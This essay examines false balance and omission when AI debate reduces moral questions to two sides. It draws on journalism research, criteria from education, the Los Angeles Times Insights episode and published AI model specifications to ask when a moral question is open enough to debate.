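# False balance when AI debate reduces moral questions to two opposing sides

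## What AI debate is and what false balance means

AI debate is a procedure in which AI systems argue for competing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The judge can be a person, a group or another AI model. Researchers proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. Someone who could not work out an answer alone may still be able to tell which of two arguments holds up under criticism.

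False balance is an older concern from journalism. It means presenting positions as more equal in support or merit than they are. The usual example is a broadcaster that gives a climate scientist and a climate sceptic the same airtime. An AI debate on a moral question has a similar format, with two speakers, equal turns and a listener who has to assess what they say, so the organiser can repeat the broadcaster's mistake. The organiser can also leave out defensible views. If people hold four such views on a question, a debate with two speakers leaves two of those views without an advocate.

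### The basic procedure

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the simplest version, which has two debaters:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
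5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge works from a plain instruction, for example to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

In their worked example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge follows this single line of argument instead of reviewing every consideration about beaches and temperatures, and treats it as evidence about the rest because each debater had an incentive to pick the strongest reply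 available. A debater who changes answers midway loses. If Alice responds to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, Bob should win however good Hawaii is, because Alice should have proposed it at the start.

AI debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting, and they use a mathematical example to show why it might hold. Suppose Alice falsely states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also give a subtotal for each half of the range. At least one subtotal has to be false, so Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again and Bob points again, until they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. More generally, debate with perfect play lets a judge who can do only quick computations settle any problem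 in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which debate raised the accuracy of a judge that saw only six pixels of each image from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Unlike the argument about primes, which ends in a fact the judge can check, an argument about whether eating meat is wrong has no final step that everyone would accept.

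The version above is an open debate, in which the debaters choose which answers to defend. In an assigned debate, the organiser chooses the positions and gives one to each debater. An organiser who assigns positions on a moral question decides before the debate begins which answers the judge will hear defended.

### Why AI systems might debate moral questions

Some philosophers expect humanity to face irreversible choices, such as whether to spread to other stars, and want a period of moral inquiry, which they call the long reflection, to come first. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection* describes it as a hypothetical period in which humanity works out how best to realise its long-term potential, with proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years. William MacAskill, one of the philosophers behind the idea, suggested a role for AI in the Future of Life Institute interview *Moral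 Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). AI agents would do moral philosophy and present arguments to people, who would still judge what is right and wrong, at least at first. Debate suits this arrangement because a person may miss the flaw in a machine's clever moral argument, and an opposing debater has a reason to point it out. The EA Forum entry also records the objection that making humanity safe enough to reflect would itself require the kind of irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, instead wants AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions themselves, once people have aligned and tested them well.

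In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe CONSIDER, a prototype they built for topics such as abortion, immigration and war. A user explains a view to one AI agent. A second agent writes a profile of an opponent, with core values, fixed commitments and a main reason for rejecting the user's stance, and a third argues with the user from that profile. CONSIDER has no judge and gives no verdict, so it is related to AI debate but is not an example of it. Its rationale still applies to AI debate. They take it from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which argues that an opponent may be right or may hold a part of the truth that the user lacks, and that even an opponent who is wholly wrong helps the user understand their own view.

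### Balance and false balance in the news

In *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, Terzian (2025) dates the norm of journalistic balance in Britain and America to the first half of the twentieth century, when reporters admired scientific objectivity, wanted their new profession to look neutral and hoped to let citizens make up their own minds. The media scholar Robert Entman gave the standard statement of the norm in 1989, which is that reporters should present legitimate spokespersons for the conflicting sides of any significant dispute and give both roughly equal attention.

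Critics doubted the practice well before that. In 1972 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman described objectivity in the newsroom as a "strategic ritual", and in 1992 Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters observed that balance often takes the place of checking. A reporter on a deadline who cannot tell which of two experts is right can quote both. Journalists also do this when the facts are available. During the 2019 British election the Conservatives said that they were building 40 new hospitals, which public documents contradicted. The BBC's fact-checkers reported the contradiction online, but its main television bulletin set Boris Johnson's claim beside Jeremy Corbyn's rebuttal without saying which was right.

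The critics' best-known numbers are about climate change and come from Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), *Balance as bias*. They searched four leading American newspapers, including the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*, for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002, leaving out opinion pieces and letters. They found 3,543 articles and read a random sample of 636. They sorted the relevant articles by how each treated the human contribution to warming. An article could report only that humans contribute, give both sides but stress that humans contribute, give both sides roughly equal attention, or stress the doubts. In a pilot round, the two researchers coded articles separately and reached 93% agreement.

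Of the 340 articles that dealt with the human contribution, 52.65% were balanced, giving roughly equal attention to the view that humans were warming the planet and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of the warming. Another 35.29% gave both sides but stressed the human contribution. Boykoff and Boykoff thought these came closest to the state of the science, which they took mainly from the reports of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In 1988 and 1989, most coverage followed the scientists rather than balancing the two views. The newspapers drifted away from the scientists' view from 1990, as the issue became political and a small group of sceptics learned how to get quoted.

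Citing the 52.65% as a fact about newspapers today would be a mistake. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) covers 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% represented the science accurately and 150, or just under 6%, were falsely balanced. False balance has probably declined, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the two studies share only two newspapers and the later one includes letters and editorials.

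### What a listener infers from a two-sided report

In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, who denied it. Read refused, and wrote in *The Guardian* that the science was as settled as the link between smoking and cancer. Chris Smith, a virologist and podcaster, took Read's place on the programme. About 97% of the scientific community agreed at the time that climate change was real.

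Terzian opens with this case because it shows how the BBC could leave listeners with a false belief without anyone saying anything false. The station framed the matter as a dispute, partly by staging a debate and partly by asking a yes-or-no question that would be pointless if the answer were known. A listener who accepts that framing believes there is a live controversy, and can easily infer that the evidence must be inconclusive and that a sensible person would suspend judgement. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey, on whose work Terzian builds, call this way of reasoning bothsiderism.

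Terzian argues that it can be quite reasonable for a listener to treat a question as open after hearing a falsely balanced debate, even though this looks like a mistake. Suppose that you find an unsigned painting in your grandmother's things and take it to two art historians, who disagree about whether it is by a famous painter. You know nothing about art, so you rightly leave the question open. Now suppose that you read about a similar dispute in a newspaper, and the reporter fails to mention that one of the historians uses a method that nearly all the others reject. The two situations look the same to you. In both, you rely on what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good the evidence is. A BBC invitation suggests that a guest is credible, and a disagreement between two credible guests suggests that the facts do not settle the matter. Terzian claims only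 that listeners take both sides to have met some minimum standard, not that they infer an even split. The other guest cannot easily undo this effect. Even if Smith had answered every point that Foster made, listeners would still have known that the BBC thought Foster worth inviting.

The rest of the argument relies on what the philosopher Paul Grice called "implicature", meaning what speakers convey without stating it. Hearers assume that a speaker is being cooperative and has a reason for what he says. Two contradictory claims about the climate cannot both be true, so a station that broadcasts both gives its listeners more than they need, and they look for a reason. They may naturally guess that the experts are divided, or that both sides have something worthwhile to contribute. The producers may have intended to convey neither, and may even have hoped that Foster would make a fool of himself.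 Terzian therefore classes these guesses as audience-implicatures, the philosopher Jennifer Saul's term for conclusions that an audience reasonably takes a speaker to be conveying, whether or not the speaker meant them. Any experienced broadcaster could predict these conclusions, so Terzian considers the BBC reckless or at least negligent.

I think most readers would agree that much of this carries over to AI debate, but one link in the chain should be weaker.

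Unlike a radio guest, who presumably believes what he says, a debater in an assigned debate argues for whatever position it is given. A judge who knows this cannot treat the debaters' disagreement as a sign that informed people disagree. The choice of positions is still informative, because an organiser thought both were worth hearing. Experiments have measured how false balance affects news readers, and a judge reading a debate is in a similar position.

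### Omission and false balance in a moral debate

A live position is one that informed people hold and can defend with reasons. An organiser who gives such a position no speaker commits the error of omission. In a debate on eating meat, for example, one debater might argue that killing animals for food is always wrong and the other that animals' interests count for nothing. Many thoughtful people believe neither. They care about animal suffering and object to factory farms, but see nothing wrong with eating an animal that lived well and died without pain. A judge who has to choose between the two speakers may never consider this view, or may consider it but be unable to vote for it.

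Hohnen-Ford and colleagues see a related danger in their own tool, CONSIDER. Language models have moral and political biases, so the opponents it generates could come from a narrow range of moral outlooks, giving users the appearance of pluralism with little actual diversity. Critics of political journalism have long made the same complaint about the "seesaw" model of two opposed sides, which tends to exclude people who were already on the margins. A 2007 report for the BBC Trust was titled *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel*.

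False balance is a different fault from leaving out a speaker. In a debate on whether slavery is wrong, each answer might have one debater and equal turns, with a judge told to start neutral. This format suggests that the question is open and that the defence of slavery is roughly as credible as its condemnation. Terzian lists climate change, creationism and the moral standing of slavery among the subjects on which misapplied balance can mislead an audience.

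An organiser needs to know which fault a debate has, because adding a speaker to fix an omission can make false balance worse. A third speaker would improve the debate about meat, but one in the debate about slavery, arguing perhaps that it is acceptable under humane masters, would make the question look even more open. Some debates have both faults. BBC Radio Cambridgeshire had two speakers debate a settled question and left out the people who disagree about which climate measures governments should put first, one of the questions Terzian suggests the station could have asked.

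### Where the comparison with journalism is weak

Boykoff and Boykoff could call newspaper coverage distorted because they could compare it with the IPCC's reports. Ethics has no equivalent body and no agreed measurements, and people disagree about who the experts are. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues treat this as one mark of radical moral disagreement, in which the parties differ about evidence, expertise and whom to trust as well as about values. A survey of moral philosophers would show what they think, but a devout Catholic or a committed Marxist could fairly ask why their views should settle a moral question.

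Ross Gelbspan, a journalist and critic of false balance whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, objected to equal weight on scientific questions but defended it on political and social ones, where he considered it a basic check on bias. Boykoff and Boykoff separated the two kinds of question less carefully. They also coded how newspapers covered what to do about warming, found that 78.20% of 367 articles balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones, and counted this as bias too, on the ground that scientists agreed on the need for mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the coverage of the science had real problems, but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff's paper mixes scientific findings with claims about what ought to be done. The objection seems right. Climate scientists can establish that people are warming the planet, but how much the present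 generation should give up for later ones is partly a moral question, and a scientific consensus has no special authority on the moral part.

Terzian's argument is limited by its assumption that the disputed claim is factual, so that two people who contradict each other cannot both be right. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are true or false in that way. Even if they are not, "the experts are divided" is still a claim about what people think, and a count of opinions in a named group can show it to be false, for slavery as well as for the climate. But a count cannot refute "both sides have something worthwhile to contribute", because that is a judgement of merit. A view with little merit can have wide support. Aristotle defended slavery, and a poll of educated Athenians in his day would probably have found that few opposed it.

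## Deciding whether a moral question is open enough to debate

An organiser who declines to stage a debate on whether slavery is wrong has judged that the question is closed. Few people would disagree, but their reasons might differ. Some would say that almost everybody agrees about slavery, others that the arguments for it are bad, and others that a free society cannot treat people's freedom as negotiable. The organiser's choice of reason hardly matters for slavery, but it matters a great deal for eating meat, where the reasons lead to different decisions about whether to hold a debate.

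Before applying any test, the organiser should write the question out in full, since a topic usually contains both open and settled questions. Almost nobody disputes that slavery was wrong, but people dispute what governments owe the descendants of enslaved people. Assisted dying divides parliaments, yet nobody would stage a debate on whether doctors may kill patients who want to live.

### How journalists sort questions

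Journalists make this kind of decision daily, usually without a written rule. In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American reporting on Vietnam, the media scholar Daniel Hallin described the pattern as three concentric spheres. The innermost is the sphere of consensus, which covers subjects like motherhood and apple pie. Reporters there feel no duty to find an opponent and may openly celebrate a shared value. Around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes election campaigns and debates in Congress. Reporters owe balance to both sides only in this sphere. The outermost is the sphere of deviance, which contains people and opinions that mainstream politics considers unworthy of a hearing. Reporters expose them, condemn them or leave them out.

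When journalists treat a moral question as closed, the opposing answers fall into two of these spheres. Condemning slavery, for example, belongs to the sphere of consensus, and defending it belongs to the sphere of deviance. American regulators once drew a similar line. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to air contrasting views on controversial matters, but the Federal Communications Commission, which enforced the doctrine, made clear that it did not intend to secure airtime for Communists.

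Hallin was describing what journalists do, and his history of the war is a good reason not to turn the description into a rule. Early television coverage tended to treat anti-war protesters as deviant. Coverage changed when senators and officials began to disagree in public, which brought criticism of the war into the sphere of legitimate controversy. Many of the critics' arguments were years old by then. An organiser who uses news coverage to decide which moral questions are open learns what powerful people disagree about, which is weak evidence about which answers can be defended.

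### Three criteria from the classroom

Teachers face a similar problem to the organiser's. They can teach one answer as correct, or present several and let pupils choose. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about when each approach is right, mostly over three criteria.

The behavioural criterion counts a question as controversial if enough people disagree about it. The Crick Report (1998), which led to compulsory citizenship lessons in England, similarly defined an issue as controversial when it commonly divides society and sizeable groups would explain or solve it in incompatible ways. This criterion is attractive because anyone can check it with a survey. R. F. Dearden objected in *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981) that it makes controversy too easy to create, since any claim becomes controversial once enough people deny it, however ignorant or self-interested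 they are. In 2014, for example, the Islamic State's magazine *Dabiq* published a defence of enslaving Yazidi women. Requiring a minimum number of dissenters would keep the question of slavery closed, but a movement could then open any question by recruiting enough people, and the debate's organiser would still have to decide whose opinions to count.

Dearden preferred an epistemic criterion, under which a question is controversial if people can reasonably hold opposing answers to it. He took reason to mean the knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that a society has developed so far, so a question can stop being controversial as understanding improves. Michael Hand defended this criterion at length in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). Hand starts from the claim that schools exist mainly to help pupils think and act rationally. A teacher who presents two answers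 as equally defensible, when the arguments clearly favour one, misleads pupils about which answer is better supported. A debate organiser who wants a judge to follow the better argument has the same reason to avoid this.

Hand's earlier paper, *Should We Teach Homosexuality as a Controversial Issue?* (2007), shows how much the criterion can demand. He examined the main arguments that gay sex is wrong, found that none succeeds, and concluded that schools should teach that it is morally acceptable. Many religious believers think at least one of those arguments succeeds. Applying the criterion requires someone to decide which arguments are good, and people disagree about the standards for judging moral arguments as well as the results.

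To call a question open before an AI debate, the organiser needs to know only that at least two answers each have some argument that familiar objections do not defeat. This makes the epistemic criterion less circular than it seems, because the organiser does not need to know in advance which answer has the best arguments, which is what the debate is meant to find out. The defence of slavery fails even this weak test. Its stock arguments relied on false claims that enslaved people were inferior, or on a right to own people that slaveholders would never have accepted had they been the property.

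Hand also describes a political criterion, which he rejects. On this view, teachers should treat a moral answer as settled only if it follows from the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights and freedom of conscience. The reasoning is that the state should not take sides on private moral matters. Similarly, under the British government's 2022 guidance on political impartiality in English schools, teachers must balance political issues but may treat some shared principles, such as opposition to racism, as settled.

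Public values settle too few moral questions. They do not entail that betraying a friend or breaking a promise to a dying parent is wrong, yet it would be odd to teach either as a controversy. They also differ between countries, and an AI debate may have judges in several. Most organisers are not governments, so the reason for restraint may not apply to them.

### Slavery, meat and assisted dying under each test

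The table gives a rough answer for each test, taking Britain and the United States as the setting.

| Test | Is it wrong to own slaves? | Is it wrong to eat meat when other food is available? | Should the law let dying adults have help to end their lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallin's spheres | Closed: wrong | Mostly closed: acceptable | Open |
| Behavioural criterion | Closed: wrong, if a handful of dissenters do not count | Nearly closed by conduct, open among philosophers | Open |
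| Epistemic criterion | Closed: wrong | Open, on most accounts | Open, on most accounts |
| Political criterion | Closed: wrong | Open | Disputed |

The tests for whether a question is open disagree most about eating meat. Newspapers print recipes for roast lamb without a reply from a vegetarian, and the issue looks like a controversy only when a column or a campaign raises it. Nearly everyone eats meat. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan. Philosophers are far more divided. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, 48% thought it permissible in ordinary circumstances to eat both meat and other animal products, and about 45% thought eating meat was wrong. The political criterion also leaves the question open, because the values of a liberal democracy concern relations between citizens and do not settle the moral standing of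 animals.

So an organiser who went by the news, or by what people eat, would never hold a debate on meat, while one who went by the arguments probably would. But some followers of Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) attacked factory farming, would say the epistemic criterion also closes the question for factory-farmed meat, against the majority view.

Assisted dying looks like a clear case of legitimate controversy. In June 2025 the House of Commons voted 314 to 291, in a free vote, for a bill to legalise it in England and Wales. But the question may not be open under the political criterion. In 1997 six prominent philosophers, including John Rawls, Robert Nozick and Judith Jarvis Thomson, argued in a US Supreme Court filing known as "The Philosophers' Brief" that a free society must let competent, terminally ill patients make this choice. The court unanimously declined to recognise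 such a right. If the philosophers were correct about what liberal values entail, the political criterion settles the question in favour of assisted dying, and an organiser who followed it would have no reason to invite an opponent to speak. That seems a poor result, because thoughtful people, including many doctors and disability campaigners, have serious arguments on both sides.

The epistemic criterion is the best of the tests for AI debate, because a judge is supposed to respond to reasons. Its weakness is that organisers tend to find their own side's reasons good. Counting how many informed people hold a view is a useful check on this bias. If many hold a view that the organiser considers indefensible, the organiser should look for the best version of their case before concluding that there isn't one. The definition of a live position combines the two tests.

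### Where surveys find near-consensus

Some moral agreement extends to almost every society that anthropologists have studied. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours, dividing resources fairly and respecting other people's property. People approved of the cooperative behaviour in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance. But principles this general leave most practical questions undecided, and slaveholders appealed to respect for property to defend slavery.

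Near-consensus across countries is rarer on particular practices. In 2014 the Pew Research Center published a survey of people in 40 countries about eight practices, and adultery came closest. In the median country 78% called it morally unacceptable, and France, at 47%, was the only country where fewer than half did. The medians were 62% for gambling, 59% for homosexuality, 56% for abortion and 14% for contraception. Pollsters pick questions that divide people and rarely ask whether something like slavery is wrong, so figures like these make moral disagreement look more common than it is.

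Whether a moral question is close to consensus depends on the group, as same-sex marriage shows. In surveys that Pew published in 2023, 92% of Swedes favoured letting gay and lesbian couples marry, and 2% of Nigerians did. Both countries are close to consensus, but on opposite answers. Calling a question near-consensus is therefore of little use unless the organiser names the group. The example is also a problem for the view that agreement tracks the truth, because if moral answers can be mistaken, at least one of these near-consensuses must be.

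Counting opinions can also make a question look open when few people who have thought about it would say it is. The *Gender Social Norms Index* (United Nations Development Programme, 2023) reported that about a quarter of people think a man is justified in beating his wife. The figure comes from a ten-point scale and includes everyone who chose any answer other than "never justifiable", so it overstates outright support. Even so, a quarter is a much larger minority than most settled questions have. A simple behavioural criterion would put wife-beating ahead of eating meat as a subject for debate, which is a strong reason not to rely on that criterion alone.

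Other moral questions divide people almost evenly. In a 2020 paper in *PNAS*, Edmond Awad and colleagues put three trolley problems to 70,000 people in 42 countries. While 81% found it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, only 51% approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. The participants volunteered through a website and do not represent their countries. For the footbridge case, at least, giving each side one speaker and equal time would roughly reflect how many people hold each view.

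### The *Los Angeles Times* and the Klan

In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* showed what can happen when a system supplies other views without checking whether a question is open. The newspaper had begun using a tool called Insights to add AI-generated notes to its opinion pieces. According to the newspaper's *Insights* page, the tool placed each piece on a political spectrum, summarised it and listed different views from various sources, and it made "no judgment on the quality" of any viewpoint. Patrick Soon-Shiong, the newspaper's owner, announced the launch on 3 March and promised readers "more varied viewpoints".

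One of the pieces was a column by Gustavo Arellano, who wanted Anaheim, California, to remember that it had thrown four members of the Ku Klux Klan off its city council a century earlier. Under the heading "Different views on the topic", Insights added that local histories sometimes present the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". Another note, which TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* also reproduces, cited critics who complained that attention to the Klan distracts from the diverse city Anaheim has become. No editor checked the notes before publication. Ryan Mac, a *New York Times* reporter, drew attention to them, and the *Los Angeles Times* removed them from the column within hours.

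Arellano partly defended the tool. He wrote on 7 March that news reports had quoted its sentence about local histories without the phrase "minimizing its ideological threat". The full sentence criticises the histories for playing down the Klan. His own column made the same argument, as UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, notes in its summary of his reply. But he called the tool's other two notes "wildly out of context".

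He was right about the cut, since TheWrap's subheading stopped at "explicitly hate-driven movement", although the body of the story printed the whole sentence. The newspaper's managing editor, Hector Becerra, made the same complaint to his staff in April. According to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, Becerra said the note had not defended the Klan, but conceded that its wording was so passive and "almost, like, backwards" that people could misread it.

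The missing words cannot be the whole explanation, because The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day before generating sympathetic view* quoted the sentence in full and still described it as a defence of the Klan. The heading probably contributed, since readers expect a sentence under "Different views on the topic" to disagree with the column above it, and this column condemned the Klan. On Terzian's account of false balance, that is a reasonable inference from the format. The heading presented a bad argument as an alternative view, even though the sentence reporting that argument also criticised it.

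The tool was designed to add different views to every opinion piece, so it was bound to reach a moral question that had none worth adding. Arellano's column raised such a question, and the tool added some anyway. An organiser who puts every moral question through the same two-sided debate will get similar results, argued more persuasively. A related question was open, since historians have long disagreed about why so many ordinary Protestants joined the Klan in the 1920s. Under a heading such as "How historians explain the Klan's appeal", the tool could have added something useful without suggesting that the Klan's merits were in dispute.

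The newspaper's union had objected to AI analysis that no editor had vetted. An editor would probably have caught this case, but reviewing the analysis afterward is a weak substitute for deciding beforehand which questions should have opposing views. In April the newspaper was still running Insights on other opinion pieces.

### What AI companies ask of their models

Companies that build AI models have had to write their own versions of these tests because people constantly ask the models moral questions. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) instructed them to generally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance when asked whether euthanasia should be legal. If asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, they were to state clearly that these are wrong. More broadly,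 models were to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them where several significant views existed, but to answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality" where there was no valid opposing view.

All three classroom criteria appear in these rules. The rules treat slavery as closed because it violates fundamental human rights, which is a political criterion. Whether an opposing view is valid is an epistemic criterion, and how widely people accept it is a behavioural one. OpenAI did not explain what a model should do when the criteria conflict. For example, a model that gave views space in proportion to their acceptance would give the case against eating meat a sentence or two, but it might give that case half the answer if it went by the strength of the arguments.

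On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses they would like it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. The wording of the euthanasia and slavery examples dates from 2025, so anyone who wants to rely on them should still check the current text. The rules also do not guarantee how the models behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models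 "do not yet fully reflect" them.

These rules cover what a model volunteers, so they do little to stop an organiser from staging a bad debate. The 2025 edition told models to argue for almost any point on the spectrum of opinion when a user asked, and gave an essay on why Stalin was a good leader as an acceptable example. The 2026 edition also allows explicit requests for a perspective, and an instruction to defend one side of a debate is such a request. So the organiser cannot expect the debater to object that the question is closed.

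Another worry is that when an organiser forces a model trained to stay neutral to judge a contested question, its verdict may not mean much. In a joking example from the 2025 edition, a user insists that the model pick a side in an unnamed debate, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and announce the result.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* cautions that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The political criterion rests on similar reasoning, applied to the state instead of a company. The 2025 rule on slavery shows that OpenAI would still adjudicate a few questions, and it is hard to see how it could avoid doing so, because a model that stayed neutral on slavery would be taking the position that slavery is debatable.

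Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, draws the line in a similar place. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and mostly keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself, as a judge or civil servant would. This applies where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic says it does not justify false balance. Its example of a clear case, the roundness of the earth, is empirical rather than moral, but elsewhere it lists basic norms that most people share, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with those norms, Claude should treat the conflict as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. Claude may still reach unconventional conclusions when it inquires into ethics, as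 long as its conduct stays conventional. An AI debate is a form of inquiry, so on this approach models can use it to consider ideas that they should not act on.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, proposes a different standard, maximum equal approval, in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). On a controversial topic, an AI system should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would accept as a fair account of their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. One advantage is that anyone can test this by showing people answers and asking whether they approve. The standard would also catch answers that mislead by selecting true facts, which a rule about accuracy alone would miss.

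The standard requires an answer to satisfy the same percentage of each side, so a tiny side has as much influence as a huge one. If 200 people defend slavery and everyone else condemns it, an answer that satisfies 90% of the condemners has to satisfy about 180 of the defenders. Stray avoids this by restricting the standard to controversial topics, so an organiser can use it only after some other test has shown that the question is open.

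### When nearly everyone is wrong

Any rule that keeps settled questions out of debate would have protected some terrible mistakes. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who suppress an opinion because they are sure it is false assume that they cannot be mistaken, yet whole ages have been as mistaken as individuals. One of his examples is Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill considered the most enlightened ruler of his time, but who persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed that they would destroy society.

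A case Mill could not have known about fits the point even better. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that England should stop punishing sex between men, which was then a capital crime. He examined the supposed harms, including claims that it weakened men, reduced the population and left women without husbands, and concluded that none justified the law. He did not publish the essay. England hanged two men for sodomy as late as 1835, and the essay first appeared in print in 1978.

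The question would have counted as closed in 1785 under Hallin's spheres or any head count. The epistemic criterion does better, because Bentham, much like Hand two centuries later, examined the arguments and found them inadequate. But Dearden ties the criterion to the critical standards a society has reached, and most educated Englishmen of the time would have been confident that their views met those standards. The criterion helps only if someone examines the arguments, because an organiser who decides what is "contrary to reason" by what feels obvious will repeat the prevailing view.

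Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that people today are probably taking part in some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. His first argument is inductive. Most societies in history have done so, and there is no good reason to think ours is an exception. His second argument is that a society can go badly wrong in many separate ways, for instance about whose interests count or what people owe to strangers and future generations, so avoiding every error is hard even if each one is unlikely. With twenty independent chances of error and a 95% probability of getting each one right, the probability of getting them all right is only about 36%. Williams concludes that societies should urgently search for their own moral errors and keep enough flexibility and spare resources to change course when they find one.

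This is a strong argument for looking for moral mistakes, but a much weaker one for reopening any particular question, because it doesn't show which of today's certainties is mistaken. People remember Bentham because he turned out to be right, and they have forgotten most of the dissenters who were wrong. An organiser who gave every rejected moral view a full debate would spend nearly all the time on bad ones.

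History offers some guidance about which widely held moral views might be wrong. Many of the errors that people now regret harmed a group that had no say in the matter, as slavery did, or punished conduct that hurt nobody, as the sodomy laws did. Eating meat could be an error of the first kind, since most people approve of it and the animals cannot object. The condemnation of slavery fits neither kind. Opponents of abortion will say that abortion fits the first, because a fetus has no say, and they are entitled to make that case. An organiser can use this pattern to find questions worth debating, but not to answer them. Past errors are a good reason to debate eating meat, even though most people consider it settled, but almost no reason to debate slavery.

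### Hearing dissent without giving it equal standing

Mill argued against silencing people, which is different from asking for equal time. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and he welcomed that, but he regretted that people forget the reasons for beliefs nobody challenges. He wanted teachers to find a way to make the difficulties of a question as vivid as if a real opponent were pressing them. A debate in which an AI system is told to attack the accepted view comes close to what he wanted.

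There are precedents for hearing an opponent on these terms. Mill mentions the devil's advocate, an official whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against candidates for sainthood. Appointing one did not imply that the Church was evenly divided over the candidate. In education, Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014) recommend "soft-directive teaching", in which teachers make clear which answer they think is correct but still encourage pupils to argue against it. A debate organiser could similarly ask the judge whether a critic has found a flaw in the usual argument against slavery, rather than whether slavery is wrong, which would put the two speakers on an equal footing. The critic would still get a hearing but would clearly bear the burden of proof.

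The Klan note shows how easily an attempt to hear a view without endorsing it can fail. The note clearly didn't endorse the view, since it reported it second hand and criticised it in the same sentence, but people dropped the criticism as soon as they began to quote it. Many readers will never see that a view has lower standing if this appears only in a clause at the end of a sentence or a disclaimer at the end of a transcript. It should appear in the question and the heading. Even then, the invitation to speak may leave some false balance. Experiments on warnings about false balance have mostly used settled factual claims, so they are an uncertain guide to how well a warning would work for moral questions.

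Mill also thought that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them, because a half-hearted version teaches nothing. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found some support for this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), an experiment in which groups facing a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than groups facing someone playing the part. An AI debater assigned a side is also playing a part. It may do better than a person would, since a capable model can build a strong case without conviction, but an organiser should not assume so. A sensible precaution would be to take the arguments from the writings of people who held the view.

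The introduction to a debate can tell the judge how unusual a view is, but the judge must still be free to accept the argument for it. Suppose an organiser in 1785 had let someone read Bentham's essay aloud, introduced it as the opinion of almost nobody, and told the judges they could not find in its favour. The organiser would have described the essay's support accurately, but the hearing would have been useless for finding the error in the prevailing view.

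Whether to stage a debate on a question like slavery depends on the audience. A small panel looking for moral blind spots can listen to a defence of slavery with little risk, because its members know why they are hearing it and can ask for the other side's evidence. An organiser who broadcasts the same exchange to people who have been told only that two AI systems will debate slavery repeats the BBC's mistake of false balance, on a question even less suited to debate.

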